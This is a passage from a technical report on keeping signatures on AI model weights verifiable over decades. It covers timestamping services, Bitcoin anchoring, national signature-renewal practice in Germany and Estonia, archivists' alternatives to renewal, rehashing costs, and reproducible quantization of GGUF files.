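The newspaper proves only the month. To confirm the exact second, the verifier has to either trust that Guardtime ran the calendar honestly or find someone who saved its entries as they appeared. Guardtime distributes new entries almost immediately, so others can keep independent copies. *Blockchain-based publishing layer for the Keyless Signing Infrastructure* (Jämthagen and Hell, 2017) describes several limitations of the earlier ways of publishing the codes and proposes using a blockchain.

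### Logs with independent witnesses

Independent witnesses make it harder for a transparency log's operator to show different versions of the log to different people. Under the open specification *tlog witness*, the log sends each new root to the witnesses with a consistency proof. This proof is a list of hashes showing that the new tree begins with all the entries of the old one. Each witness checks the proof against the last root it saw from that log, then signs the new root and the time. The user can store these signatures with the inclusion proof and check everything offline.

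*Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a companion specification, lets verifiers require a minimum number of witnesses. If a verifier requires three out of five, and at most two are dishonest, at least one of the three signatures comes from an honest witness, and the manifest existed by the time that witness signed. The verifier doesn't know which witness is honest, so the safe choice is the latest of the three times. The precision of this date depends on the witnesses' clocks and on how often the log contacts them. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) describes a prototype that collected witnesses' signatures every 10 seconds.

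Haber and Stornetta also proposed a version of this idea in 1991, in which the file's hash selects the witnesses at random from all the service's users. If half the users would help a forger and each timestamp needs 100 witnesses, the forger would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ versions of a file to find one whose hash selected only accomplices. By contrast, a log usually has a short, public list of witnesses, so an attacker knows whom to bribe or hack.

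### Bitcoin through OpenTimestamps

Bitcoin's blockchain is a public record of payments, and computers all over the world keep copies of it. Miners add a block of payments about every ten minutes. Each block has an 80-byte header containing the root of a hash tree of the payments, the time and the hash of the previous header. Before the network accepts a block, its miner has to find a version of the header whose hash is below a set limit, which takes an enormous number of attempts. This is called proof of work. Anyone who changes an old block has to repeat the work for that block and all the later ones.

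OpenTimestamps, a project started by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, puts hashes into these blocks. Todd describes the process:

1. The user's software hashes the file, mixes in a random number and sends the resulting hash to a server.
2. Every second, the server combines the hashes it has received into a tree and passes the root to a "calendar server", which later puts a hash covering many such roots into one Bitcoin payment.
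3. A few hours later, the user's software downloads the rest of the path, which runs through the payment to the block header. The proof is then complete.

In Todd's example, 11 neighbouring hashes connect the payment to the header of block 358,391, from 28 May 2015. The public servers are free to use, and one payment can cover any number of files. Todd timestamped 750 million files from the Internet Archive this way, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive*. A calendar server can lose or withhold a proof, but it can't backdate one, because it can't add a hash to a block that already exists.

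Todd considers the time in a block header very likely to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft that uses model weights as its opening example, explains that the miner chooses this time within limits. It must be later than the median of the previous 11 blocks' times, and no more than about two hours ahead of the clocks of the computers that accept the block. Block 156,114, for example, has a time about two hours earlier than the block before it. Fassbender's proposal therefore treats the block's number as the exact result and the time as an approximation.

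The verifier doesn't have to trust any single organisation, but the miners who control most of the mining power must be honest. The verifier also needs the genuine block headers. Fassbender concedes that the verification program published with the proposal gets them from a single website, and that this makes the result "unverifiable" under the draft's own rules.

An uncertainty of a few hours hardly matters to someone checking a model a century later. But a date that imprecise can't show that a Sigstore signer signed within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, so an archive still needs the original authority's timestamp. In *Distributed Ledger Time-Stamp*, Cisbani, Ribaudo and Damiano (2026) propose adding blockchain evidence to ordinary timestamp tokens while keeping them readable by existing software.

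A token from an officially approved authority may also carry more weight in court. Fassbender notes that EU law presumes the date in a "qualified" timestamp to be accurate, and that a Bitcoin proof has no such status. Guardtime's service lost its qualified status on 12 June 2025.

### When signatures fail or operators stop

| Method | Attackers can forge signatures | The operators stop |
|---|---|---|
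| Newspaper | Printed hashes are unaffected | The stored path and a library copy are enough |
| Guardtime | Extended timestamps are safe if the verifier uses the printed code | Extended timestamps still work, but others need a copy of the calendar |
| Witnessed log | Attackers can sign a false root with any date | Stored proofs work for as long as their signatures are secure |
| OpenTimestamps | Old blocks are unaffected | Complete proofs need only the block headers, but incomplete ones need a calendar server's records |

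Witnessed logs are the most vulnerable to broken signature schemes. An attacker who can forge every witness's signature can invent a log and backdate it to 2026. A copy of the real root from before the break would expose the fraud, but *tlog witness* only requires witnesses to store the latest root. Adding witnesses that use post-quantum signatures would help.

The log's operator can also have its roots published elsewhere. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* describes small timestamp services that send a monthly root to a larger one, which publishes its own root widely. Verifiers then don't have to trust the small service completely. Fassbender recommends putting log roots into Bitcoin for the same purpose. A root alone doesn't identify the log or the number of entries, so the operator should timestamp a record that includes both.

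A custodian can avoid most losses from a service's closure by completing each proof early. With Guardtime, the custodian does this by extending the timestamp after the next monthly publication, and with OpenTimestamps, by downloading the full path. The custodian needs to save log proofs immediately, because operators such as Sigstore retire old logs. Guardtime promises two months' notice before it ends the service, but a company that fails suddenly may not be able to give any.

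### Stolen coins and rewritten blocks

Bitcoin users authorise payments with signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, the kind that came under suspicion in December 2026. Someone who could forge these signatures could steal coins by making new payments in new blocks, but this would not change the old blocks, which hashing protects. Even a forged signature on the payment carrying a timestamp would not affect the date, because the proof only shows that those bytes were in the block.

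Large thefts could weaken the record indirectly. The price of bitcoin would probably collapse, and miners, who are paid in bitcoin, would switch off their machines. Mining could also decline without an attack, because the number of new coins miners receive halves about every four years and transaction fees may not make up the difference.

DSHR (2025), a blog by the digital-preservation specialist David Rosenthal, reports a 2024 estimate that gaining a majority of bitcoin's mining power would cost about $6.77 billion. The same research found that attackers may not need a majority to reverse blocks, and that they could profit by betting on bitcoin's price. For an archive, such attacks mainly threaten recent timestamps, because an attacker replacing an old block must outdo all the mining work done since.

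Suppose miners worked at a constant rate for ten years after a block and then mostly stopped. If the attacker has a times the original mining power and the remaining miners have h times, catching up takes

10 / (a − h) years.

With a = 1 and h = 0.01, the attack takes just over ten years. If faster hardware raises a to 100, it takes about five weeks. Over a century, improvements in computing could make today's work easy to repeat, and proof of work alone would then no longer protect the 2026 blocks.

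Old copies of the headers would still protect the dates. At the end of 2026 there are just under a million headers, which take up about 80 megabytes, far less than most model weights. If archives in several countries save them while mining is strong, a later forgery will not match any of their copies. Each header contains the previous header's hash, so printing the newest header's hash in a newspaper would also expose later changes to any earlier block.

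### What paper adds, and what it can't do

Nobody can recall a newspaper from thousands of homes and libraries, whereas whoever controls an online service can change what it displays, even decades later. Letters Blogatory, a lawyer's blog, makes this argument for Surety's advertisement, but adds that the advertisement helps only people who go to the library instead of relying on the website. The day's news on the surrounding pages confirms the date. Somebody could still print a false page, so a careful verifier would compare copies from several libraries, on paper or microfilm. A company could also print a hash of its own model's manifest, since a SHA-256 value is only 64 characters long.

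Widely copied files have some of the same advantage if their holders are independent and don't all update from one source. A thousand computers that automatically download the latest version could all replace a genuine hash with a false one on the same day.

But printing a hash doesn't stop other files from matching it. Surety says customers can check its timestamps "150 years from now", and Guardtime says its timestamps have no lifetime limit. Both claims depend on the hash function staying secure. Haber and Stornetta pointed out in 1991 that if a timestamp service's hash function breaks, all its earlier timestamps come into question, whereas a payment system's earlier payments would still be valid after such a break.

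As with signatures, a collision helps only an attacker who prepared both files beforehand. Todd's *SHA1 Is Broken, But It's Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps* provides a single proof that is valid for two different files with the same SHA-1 value. Both files existed by the stated date, so the date is correct, but for model weights the proof would not show which version the publisher had released. Fassbender notes that second preimages remain a danger for as long as anyone relies on the timestamp.

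Custodians therefore still need hash-tree renewal and must publish each new root. They can do this in a newspaper, which can print the output of any hash function. Bitcoin doesn't work for this renewal because every step from the payment to the block header uses SHA-256, so a stronger hash in the payment gives no protection if SHA-256 breaks.

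## Do archives renew signatures or rely on other evidence?

Governments, courts and hospitals have kept electronically signed documents since around 2000, so they had to deal with ageing signatures long before AI companies began signing weights. Some renew the evidence with new timestamps. Others, including several national archives, check a signature once when a document arrives, record the result and then rely on their own record-keeping, though many institutions have done neither.

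### Germany made renewal a duty

A 2001 German ordinance required custodians to add a new signature and a timestamp to signed data before the algorithms used to sign it became unsafe. The new signature also had to cover the earlier ones. Every year a federal agency published a list of suitable algorithms covering at least the next six years, so custodians didn't have to judge the algorithms themselves.

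Fischer-Dieskau and Wilke explained in a 2006 article that German courts presume a document with a qualified signature (one that relies on a certificate from an officially supervised provider) is genuine unless there are justified doubts. To keep that advantage, the custodian had to renew the signature in time and store the data needed to check it. If the custodian missed a renewal, the document could still serve as evidence, but its owner might find it hard to prove that it was genuine.

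Taken literally, the ordinance required custodians to sign "the data" again, which would be slow and expensive for a hospital that has to keep some records for 30 years. ArchiSig, a government-funded research project, worked out an interpretation that was cheaper to follow. In *Elektronisch signierte Dokumente* (2004), Fischer-Dieskau argued that a renewal is only a security measure and doesn't express anyone's intentions, so an archivist or an automatic process can carry it out. The archive could also renew in bulk and reread the documents only when the hash function weakens, as RFC 4998 later allowed. Other lawyers objected that the wording of the ordinance didn't permit these shortcuts. Brandner and Pordesch, who co-wrote RFC 4998, had written about the legal question with Fischer-Dieskau in 2003.

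ArchiSig also tested its design in simulated court cases. According to IABG, a German technology company, these showed that only an archive built on the ArchiSig concept offered reliable legal certainty. That result doesn't easily apply to other countries, because German law itself favoured documents with renewed signatures. Fischer-Dieskau and Wilke, who worked on the project, took a less strict view than IABG and thought a document without a renewed signature could still be useful.

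The project led to working systems. Fraunhofer SIT, a research institute, wrote software that checks an archive's algorithms against a list of suitable ones and renews signatures in bulk. The BSI, Germany's federal office for IT security, set out technical requirements in guideline TR-03125, or TR-ESOR. The BSI's *Guideline for long-term evidence preservation of digital signatures or electronic data* (2024) advises public authorities and businesses on how to follow it. A 2017 law replaced the old signature rules but kept a duty to protect signed data again when necessary.

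The German Federal Archives now run a shared interim archive for federal bodies. It regularly renews signatures under TR-03125 (Bundesarchiv, *Das Digitale Zwischenarchiv des Bundes*, 2026). The Federal Employment Agency operates the computers and charges users at cost. An agency can deposit a signed document while staff are still working on the case, so renewal doesn't have to wait until the file is closed.

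Most of these records have an end date. BSI describes the aim of TR-03125 as preserving evidence "until the end of the retention periods". When a record's period ends, the interim archive deletes it if it has no lasting value and otherwise transfers it to the Federal Archives' own storage. The interim archive also has a "locker" for records that an agency must by law keep indefinitely, which is the closest German parallel to weights that somebody wants to verify in a century.

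### Buying preservation as a service

An organisation in the EU can also pay a specialist to preserve its signatures. The EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, made "qualified preservation" a regulated service, in which a provider keeps a signature trustworthy after its original technology has aged. This service did not cover storing the document itself, which the EU left to national law until it added rules for electronic archiving in 2024.

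CENSUS's *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era* recommends this kind of preservation to banks that are thinking of re-signing everything before quantum computers arrive. CENSUS, a security company that sells such work, warns that real archives mix old signature formats and often lack some of the data needed to check them. A preservation service may be unable to recover the missing data.

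### Estonia's SHA-1 files

Estonians sign documents with their national identity cards, and from 2002 the card software saved the signed files in a format called DDOC. ID.ee's *Starting today, the default file format in ID-card software is BDOC* announced a more secure replacement some years later, but the old files remained, and they depended on the hash function SHA-1. Estonia's main timestamp service stopped accepting SHA-1 requests on 4 January 2016, according to SK ID Solutions' *SK time-stamping service to restrict the use of SHA-1 and SHA-224* (2015).

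In June 2017, four months after researchers published the first SHA-1 collision, the state gave users a tool called TeRa that searched their computers for old signed files and put each one in a new envelope with a timestamp. *The next version of the ID-card software will introduce several significant changes* (2020), from the state's Information System Authority (RIA), says the plan was to support TeRa for one year. RIA extended support because people were still using the tool, then withdrew it in September 2020 after use had fallen sharply. Software developers could still build the same function into their own systems.

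In July 2021, RIA's *The new version of the ID card software will change the status* (2021) announced that the software would now describe DDOC signatures as "valid (with a warning)" unless the file had received a timestamp before 1 July 2018. Under that rule, a file timestamped with TeRa in 2019, when the state still offered it, would still get the warning.

RIA said that SHA-1 signatures were not protected from falsification. That was cautious, since the known attacks were collisions, which didn't threaten an ordinary document from 2005. Estonia was therefore renewing at about the right time, before anyone could find second preimages. But the scheme relied on each citizen to run a program, so files on a forgotten disk, or on the computer of someone who had died, got no new timestamp.

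Public bodies had to make their own arrangements. In October 2021 twelve of them, including the foreign ministry and two universities, agreed to buy timestamps together to extend the evidential value of signed documents. TED's *Estonia-Tallinn* (2021), a notice in the EU's procurement register, gives a total value of 145,000 euros before tax, or about 12,000 euros per body. The contract wasn't limited to DDOC files. The expense will recur because the new timestamps age too. SK ID Solutions' *Changes in the Time-Stamping Service* gives the 2022 timestamp certificate a life of six years.

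Renewal also can't fix a defect in the original evidence. *Time of signing in the Estonian digital signature scheme*, by Mets and Parsovs, shows that Estonian signatures don't reliably prove when somebody signed, although many lawyers believe they do. Adding a timestamp in 2017 doesn't make the signing date any more certain.

### Institutions without a plan

Estonia and Germany prepared for cryptographic algorithms being broken. *Beweiswerterhaltung*, from Switzerland's federal IT office (BIT), treats the loss of certificates and revocation lists as a separate risk. Researchers found that several other institutions hadn't dealt with that risk.

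InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records, has studied several such institutions since it began in 1999. *Cultures of Trust* (Foscarini, 2008) describes a French land registry and the Irish tax authority. *Model for Preservation of Trustworthiness of the Digitally Signed, Timestamped and/or Sealed* (Stančić, 2018) covers two Croatian institutions and a Swedish region.

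| Institution | Signed records | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Land registry of Alsace-Moselle | Judges' entries in a database replacing 40,000 paper registers | No policy for keeping signatures usable as technology changed |
| Irish tax authority | Online tax returns | Expired certificates kept for at least ten years, but no long-term plan |
| Croatia's Financial Agency | Retirement fund records from a closed system | Nobody can validate the signatures, because the revocation lists and certificate chains are gone |
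| Croatian Tax Administration | Tax records, some from 2006 | The same loss, and no record of whether the signatures had ever been valid |
| Region Skåne, Sweden | Medical records, contracts and political decisions | Signature details copied into the archive without a check of the signature |

It seems that nobody had the job of saving the lost revocation lists, which would have taken little space. A shortage of money or expertise doesn't explain all of the losses. The French registry had a contract worth 60 million euros and identified its judges by biometric data. The Croatian Financial Agency is itself a certificate authority, and the retirement fund records carried its own qualified signatures.

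These cases matter for model weights because AI companies are at the same early stage. They have systems for signing weights, but few have published a plan for checking those signatures twenty years from now.

### The archivists' alternative

Many archivists doubt that renewal is worth the trouble. Their main reason, according to Blanchette's *The Digital Signature Dilemma* (2006), is that archives keep old documents readable by converting them to newer formats, which changes the bytes, so the signature no longer matches. An archive that leaves the bytes alone needs old software, or an emulator, to open the file. Blanchette argues that adding more timestamps makes this worse, because each one ties the archive more firmly to the original bytes.

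Blanchette describes three policies. An archive can preserve the signature along with everything needed to check it, remove the signature, or record in the catalogue that it existed and was valid. He thinks the catalogue entry fits best with how archivists work. They judge a record's authenticity by who created it, which filing system it came from, and what has happened to it since.

National archives gave similar advice in the early 2000s:

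- The US National Archives (2000) let agencies either document how they had checked a signature or preserve the ability to check it again. It considered the second approach potentially more burdensome for records with a long life. For permanent records, it also required the signer's name and the date in readable text.
- Canada's national archives (2001) said they would not try to check signatures again after receiving a record. They would infer that it was authentic from its place in the organisation's filing system and from the organisation's own reliance on that system.
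- The National Archives of Australia (2004) told agencies to consider how likely a lawsuit was. If the risk was low or average, a note about the signature would do. If it was high, the agency should keep the certificates, revocation lists and timestamps for as long as it kept the document.

Blanchette compares signatures to the DNA evidence in O. J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial. The defence successfully attacked the paperwork showing how investigators had collected and handled the samples. A signature likewise needs records of the certificate, the key and the verification to be persuasive. The comparison is a good argument for keeping those records, but it doesn't show that an archive should stop preserving the signature.

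InterPARES advised people to verify a signature on receipt, note the result, and then detach and delete the signature. Foscarini supports detaching signatures but notes that the law sometimes requires the original, that people may not trust a contractor to remove it properly, and that nobody had settled when to remove it. Stančić's team says many people now regard discarding a signature as bad practice because a court might doubt that the archive had acted in good faith.

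For model weights, deleting the signature would make little sense, because model.sig takes up almost no space and lets a later verifier repeat the archive's check. A custodian can keep it and still follow the rest of the archivists' advice.

### Recording the check on a shared ledger

A note in one archive's catalogue is only as trustworthy as that archive. Stančić's team proposed sharing the responsibility. In their TRUSTER model, several archives check each signature and record the result on a joint ledger called TrustChain:

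1. An archive submits a signed document while its certificate can still be checked.
2. The other archives check the signature with the certificate authority and vote.
3. If most of them find it valid, they add a hash computed from the document and its signature to a new block, with the date and some catalogue data.
4. Each archive signs its vote, which includes a hash of the previous block.
5. Years later, a verifier hashes the document and signature again and compares the result with the entry in the ledger.

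The verifier in step 5 doesn't need the original certificate or revocation list. The team also says archives would no longer have to renew each document's timestamp. When a signature algorithm weakens, the archives start signing their votes with a new one, and each new block protects all earlier blocks through the chain of hashes.

This saves work but doesn't end the need for renewal. If the hash function weakened, the archives would still have to read every file again, as they would under RFC 4998. Somebody also has to keep adding blocks, because if the alliance dissolved in 2060, the signatures on the last block would become less reliable over time, like any others.

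The team also acknowledges that each archive in the 2018 design takes the time from its own server, which an attacker could exploit, and suggests adding an outside timestamp to every block. The model had no working prototype at the time. It also came too late for the Croatian records, because the ledger accepts only signatures that the archives can still check.

TrustChain could still be useful for models. If ten institutions checked a Sigstore signature in 2026 and recorded that they agreed it was valid, a verifier in 2126 would have ten witnesses, even if some of the institutions had closed. Each institution would need the hashes and model.sig to check the signature, and at least one would also need the weights to confirm that the hashes matched them.

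### Would a court believe a late forgery?

GnuPG is a free program for encrypting and signing files. In April 2026 its lead developer, Werner Koch, wrote on the project's mailing list that post-quantum signatures could wait because the supposed danger was that someone would store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Bohm (2026), in *Plans for Post-Quantum Cryptography in GnuPG*, replied that somebody could also fake a signature after the algorithm had failed and "pretend it is a long term contract signed 25 years earlier".

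Hansen (2026) replied in the same thread, "This is not a serious threat." He imagined the defendant's lawyer telling the judge that nothing else in the historical record supports the contract, that anyone can now forge that kind of signature, and that the defence would like to examine the plaintiff's computers. He added that lawyers deal with forged documents all the time.

Hansen is probably right about most contracts. A real agreement that ran for 25 years would have left payments, letters and people who remembered it, and a forger would have to fake that evidence too. The forger would also get little help from German law, because the presumption that a signature is genuine depended on timely renewal.

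But the same argument can be used against a genuine signature. Suppose a company signed a model in 2026 and somebody sues over its behaviour in 2051. The company's lawyer can say that anyone could have forged the signature, and the plaintiff then has to prove by other means that the weights were the company's. A timestamp from before the signature scheme was broken would settle the point easily. Without one, the plaintiff needs the kind of historical record that Hansen assumes is available, and after eighty years there may be no computers or witnesses left.

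Most people who check a model will also never go to court over it. They will run a program, see that the signature passes and load the weights. The threat Bohm describes applies to them unless the program also requires proof that the signature existed before the break.

### Trust, copies and missed renewals

The archivists' method depends on future verifiers trusting the custodian. A national archive can reasonably expect that trust, since it has a legal duty to preserve records and usually has no stake in what they contain. A company that holds the only copy of its own model has a weaker claim to it, because the company may be the defendant in a lawsuit over the model, and its own note that it checked the signature in 2035 would count for little. Renewed timestamps from outside authorities are much more useful in that case, because they limit what the company can change later. With open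 weights, a verifier can compare copies from several holders and doesn't have to trust any one of them.

Those comparisons require independent copies. In LOCKSS, a system that libraries use to preserve electronic journals, the libraries' computers compare hashes of their copies and repair any copy that differs from the rest. If thirty universities downloaded an open model in 2026 and still had matching files in 2076, anyone could detect a forged version by comparing it with those files, even if every signature from 2026 could no longer be trusted. The universities would also need dated catalogue entries that named the publisher, since matching files don't show where they came from or when.

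However, a model that is popular in 2026 may not have surviving copies in 2076. People delete models when better ones appear, and many keep only a quantized version, which has different hashes from the original. An obscure open model could easily end up on a single server, where its evidence would be as fragile as a private company's. A company that keeps its weights secret can't rely on outside copies, but it can give the manifest's hash to any library or regulator that will take it.

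Archivists and the German rules also differ on how serious a missed renewal would be. Archivists expect other evidence to make up for it, while the German rules leave the person relying on the document to prove that it is genuine, even if someone else forgot to renew. With open weights, nobody has a duty to renew, and a missed renewal affects every user. A single library can prevent this by renewing, because its evidence record works for anyone who has the same files.

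When one company holds the weights, it decides whether to renew, but a plaintiff or a regulator may bear the loss if it doesn't. The company might benefit from a lapse, which would make it easier to deny that the weights were its own. A regulator could guard against this by keeping model.sig and its evidence record and renewing the timestamps itself, but it would still need the company's cooperation for each hash-tree renewal.

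## What makes model weights harder to carry forward than documents?

Model weights are far larger than documents. An archive of signed contracts can reread its whole collection overnight, while rereading a collection of weights takes longer and costs a little money. Conversion is a harder problem than size. Anyone who opens a contract usually sees the file that was signed, but many people run a converted copy of a model's weights that the publisher never signed, and the original signature can't verify that copy.

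### Rehashing 1.56 terabytes

According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes on the model hub Hugging Face. Its successor, described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, has the same number of parameters.

Timestamp renewal doesn't involve these files at all. The custodian hashes only a few kilobytes, which takes about a second.

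Hash-tree renewal hashes everything again with a stronger function, which means reading all 1.56 terabytes of K3. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model, depending on the hash function. At the 26-second speed, K3 would take 78 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, a faster rate that works out at 9 to 19 minutes for K3.

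The disk may well be slower than the processor. A hard disk that reads 250 megabytes a second takes an hour and three quarters to read K3. A thousand models of this size would fill about 80 disks of 20 terabytes, and reading all the disks in parallel would take about a day.

Rehashing the weights is also cheap compared with storing them. Suppose a cloud archive charges 2 cents per gigabyte for retrieval and a dollar per terabyte per month for storage, roughly what the cheapest services charge. Retrieving K3 for one hash-tree renewal would cost $31, while storing it for 25 years would cost about $470.

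The custodian should also check the file against its old hash during the same read. Otherwise, if a failing disk had damaged the file since the last check, the damaged version would get a new hash and timestamp, and the evidence would protect that version.

### Hashing on graphics processors

Both papers propose doing the hashing on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the models. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so a GPU's thousands of small cores can't share the work of hashing a file. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, instead cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a hash tree.

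The layers of a loaded model are scattered around the GPU's memory, and Gan and Ghodsi compared three ways of hashing them. Copying the layers into one continuous stretch doubles the memory needed. Hashing each layer separately gives a useful hash for each one but was usually the slowest method. Reading the layers in place, using a table of addresses, was usually the fastest, and for GPT2-XL it needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory. On the main test machine, this method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor. The gain was largest for SHA3 and smaller for SHA-256, because ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256, but even that gain reached 52 times on a data-centre GPU. Signing the result took 9 milliseconds.

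Spoczynski and Melara of Intel designed their system for models that don't fit in one GPU's memory. It loads a chunk, hashes it, frees the memory and loads the next. They claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. By their own figures, though, the connection to the GPU carries 32 gigabytes a second, or one gigabyte every 31 milliseconds, so the claim can hold only for weights that are already on the GPU. Moving K3 over that connection would take at least 49 seconds.

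Gan and Ghodsi's speedups also exclude the time needed to read the disk. The method therefore suits a company that wants to check a model every time the model is loaded, but an archive that reads from hard disks once every few decades would gain almost nothing.

An archive that does use a GPU has to record exactly how the software built the tree, including the block size, because the root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash. It should also avoid Sentry's alternative "lattice hash", which adds up the hashes of all the blocks. An attacker who can change many blocks may find changes that cancel out in the sum. Facebook's version of this hash guards against that with totals of at least 2,048 bytes, but Sentry's total is only 64 bytes.

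### Would two hashes at the start save work?

A custodian can compute two hashes of every file during the first read, for example with SHA-256 and SHA3-256. If the disk is the bottleneck, the second hash takes little extra time. The custodian lists both hashes for each file and timestamps the list.

Suppose SHA-256 starts to weaken in 2041. The SHA3-256 values still identify the weights, so the custodian only has to protect the list, the publisher's signature file and the earlier evidence, which are all small files. The custodian does this by hashing them with SHA3-256 and getting a new timestamp. RFC 4998 allows this if the custodian treats the list as the archived document.

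So the second hash saves a reread in 2041, but from then on the weights depend on SHA3-256 alone. To have two working hashes again, the custodian must read every file and compute a hash with a third function. It can do this when convenient, rather than having to finish before SHA-256 fails. Most archives periodically reread their files anyway to check for disk errors, and can compute the new hash then. The main benefit of two hashes is therefore extra time, along with some protection against a break that nobody announces. The second hash adds only 32 bytes per file, so it is well worth storing.

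### Copies that the signature doesn't cover

Archivists convert old documents so that people can still open them. Third parties do most of the conversion of model weights, and they start soon after release. One of them has published *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores most of K3's weights at about 2.5 bits each. At that precision, 2.8 trillion parameters take up a little under 0.9 terabytes. The publisher asks for donations on the model's page because even the smaller files are expensive to store.

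Some conversions quantize the weights, as this one does. Others change only the file format, but that also breaks the publisher's signature because it changes the files' hashes.

Hashing each layer's numbers instead of whole files would let a layer keep its hash after a change of format, as long as the new format stores the layer as the same bytes in the same order. A publisher could sign a list of these hashes as well as the usual manifest. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests, the signed record with a hash for every layer took between 12 and 294 kilobytes. Quantization changes the numbers themselves, so the original hashes won't match the quantized weights.

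### Why two honest conversions can differ

A verifier who has the signed original could quantize it again and compare the result with the copy. Liu and Tsai, whose study of 198 popular collections found that none recorded enough to do this reliably, worked out what information a verifier would need. They looked at GGUF files, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. In their notation, the quantized file is

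Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where T is the conversion and:

- W is the full-precision weights
- θ is the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets
- C is a calibration file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text
- M is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer
- E is the environment: the program version, the compiler, its settings and the type of processor

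E matters because the result of quantization can depend on how the processor rounds. The program divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number to be multiplied by the block's scale. To choose the scale, it tries several and keeps the one with the smallest error. That search involves many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once, at the end. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0 under the first method and 0.0001 under the second. Occasionally, such a difference leads the program to choose another scale, which changes the stored numbers.

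Liu and Tsai quantized one model on an Apple computer and an ordinary PC with the program's default settings, and the results differed for three of four formats. When they told the compiler to round twice on both machines, all four formats matched exactly. The change had no measurable effect on quality: a standard measure of error was 10.750 instead of 10.744. A proposal to make this the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

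### Rebuilding eight published files

The census covered the 198 GGUF collections that people downloaded most in August 2026. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration file were available, at least in principle. Nineteen model pages named the llama.cpp version. The GGUF format has no field for that version, the compiler or the compiler's settings.

For the trial, Liu and Tsai chose four collections from a publisher who discloses more than most, and tried to recreate two files from each:

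| What the verifier knew | Files recreated exactly |
|---|---|
| Only what the model page and its files disclosed: program version, calibration file, name of the format | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the full recipe and rounding setting, on a PC | 7 of 8 |
| The same, plus the full recipe and rounding setting, on an Apple computer | 5 of 8 |

The recipe was missing because a format name such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't determine it. The publisher had kept some parts of the models at higher precision than the standard recipe does. An IBM Granite model showed the same pattern, with 263 of its 363 parts matching under the standard recipe and all 363 under the publisher's own.

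The file that failed on both machines is the most worrying for an archive, because the information needed to repeat its conversion was lost within two years. The publisher had made it with a 2024 version of llama.cpp that compiled differently depending on the computer's processor. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and settings, and none recreated the file.

They also tried to recreate a calibration file from the same sample text, but none of its 186 entries came out exactly the same. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. A custodian therefore has to store the calibration file itself, not just instructions for making it.

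### Why a near match isn't enough

If honest conversions differ slightly, a verifier who accepts any file close to the expected one may also accept a tampered file. Liu and Tsai tested this by tampering with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. A verifier who didn't know the original environment, and so had to allow for a range of harmless differences, could miss about two million small, random changes.

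A deliberate change was harder to catch. Tiny edits to the numbers that represent a single word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and every edit was small enough to pass all the statistical tests. The method failed on one of three prompts, but it shows that a model whose weights are very close to the original's can still behave differently.

Checking a random sample doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose somebody has altered 100 of the 27 million blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model. A verifier would have to recompute about 800,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding even one of the altered blocks.

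Liu and Tsai therefore propose that verifiers accept only exact matches and that converters make exact matches possible. The converter signs a manifest of all the inputs, (H(W), θ, C, E, M), where H(W) is the hash of the original weights. Independent rebuilders repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a transparency log, so users can look up the result without repeating the conversion themselves.

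### One model, two conversions

Suppose a company publishes a model in 2026. The next year converter A moves it to GGUF at full precision, and in 2028 converter B quantizes A's file to four bits. A complete custody record would contain:

| Who | What they sign | What a later verifier can check | What the verifier takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, 2026 | Hashes of the original files | The signature and every hash | How the publisher made the model |
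| Converter A, 2027 | Hashes of the original files and the GGUF file, and the conversion program's version and settings | The conversion, by repeating it from the originals | Nothing about this step, if the result matches |
| Converter B, 2028 | Hashes of A's file, the calibration file and the four-bit file, plus the full recipe and environment | The quantization, by repeating it from A's file and the calibration file | That the calibration file is harmless |
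| Two rebuilders, 2028 | A statement that they repeated both steps and got the same hashes | Their signatures | That at least one was honest, if nobody can repeat the steps any more |

The verifier looks up the four-bit file's hash in B's statement. That statement also contains the hash of A's file, which appears in A's statement too, and A's statement leads to the publisher's manifest. The signature on each statement will age, so the custodian has to timestamp all the statements and renew them with the files.

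The custodian could delete A's file to save space, since anyone with the originals can probably make it again. Liu and Tsai tried this step on one model and got an identical file. The custodian has to keep the calibration file, which is much smaller. If the originals are lost, the verifier can no longer repeat A's conversion and has to rely on the word of A and the rebuilders that the four-bit file came from the signed model.

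By 2126, repeating B's work would require the right version of llama.cpp, the right compiler and probably an emulator for a processor that nobody makes any more. A custodian can store all of these but would be unwise to depend on them, since a two-year-old version already caused trouble. The rebuilders should do their work soon after the conversion, while it is easy, and the custodian should timestamp their results. It is safest to keep the original files as well, because the publisher's signature still covers them whatever happens to the copies.

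### A chain from training data to answers

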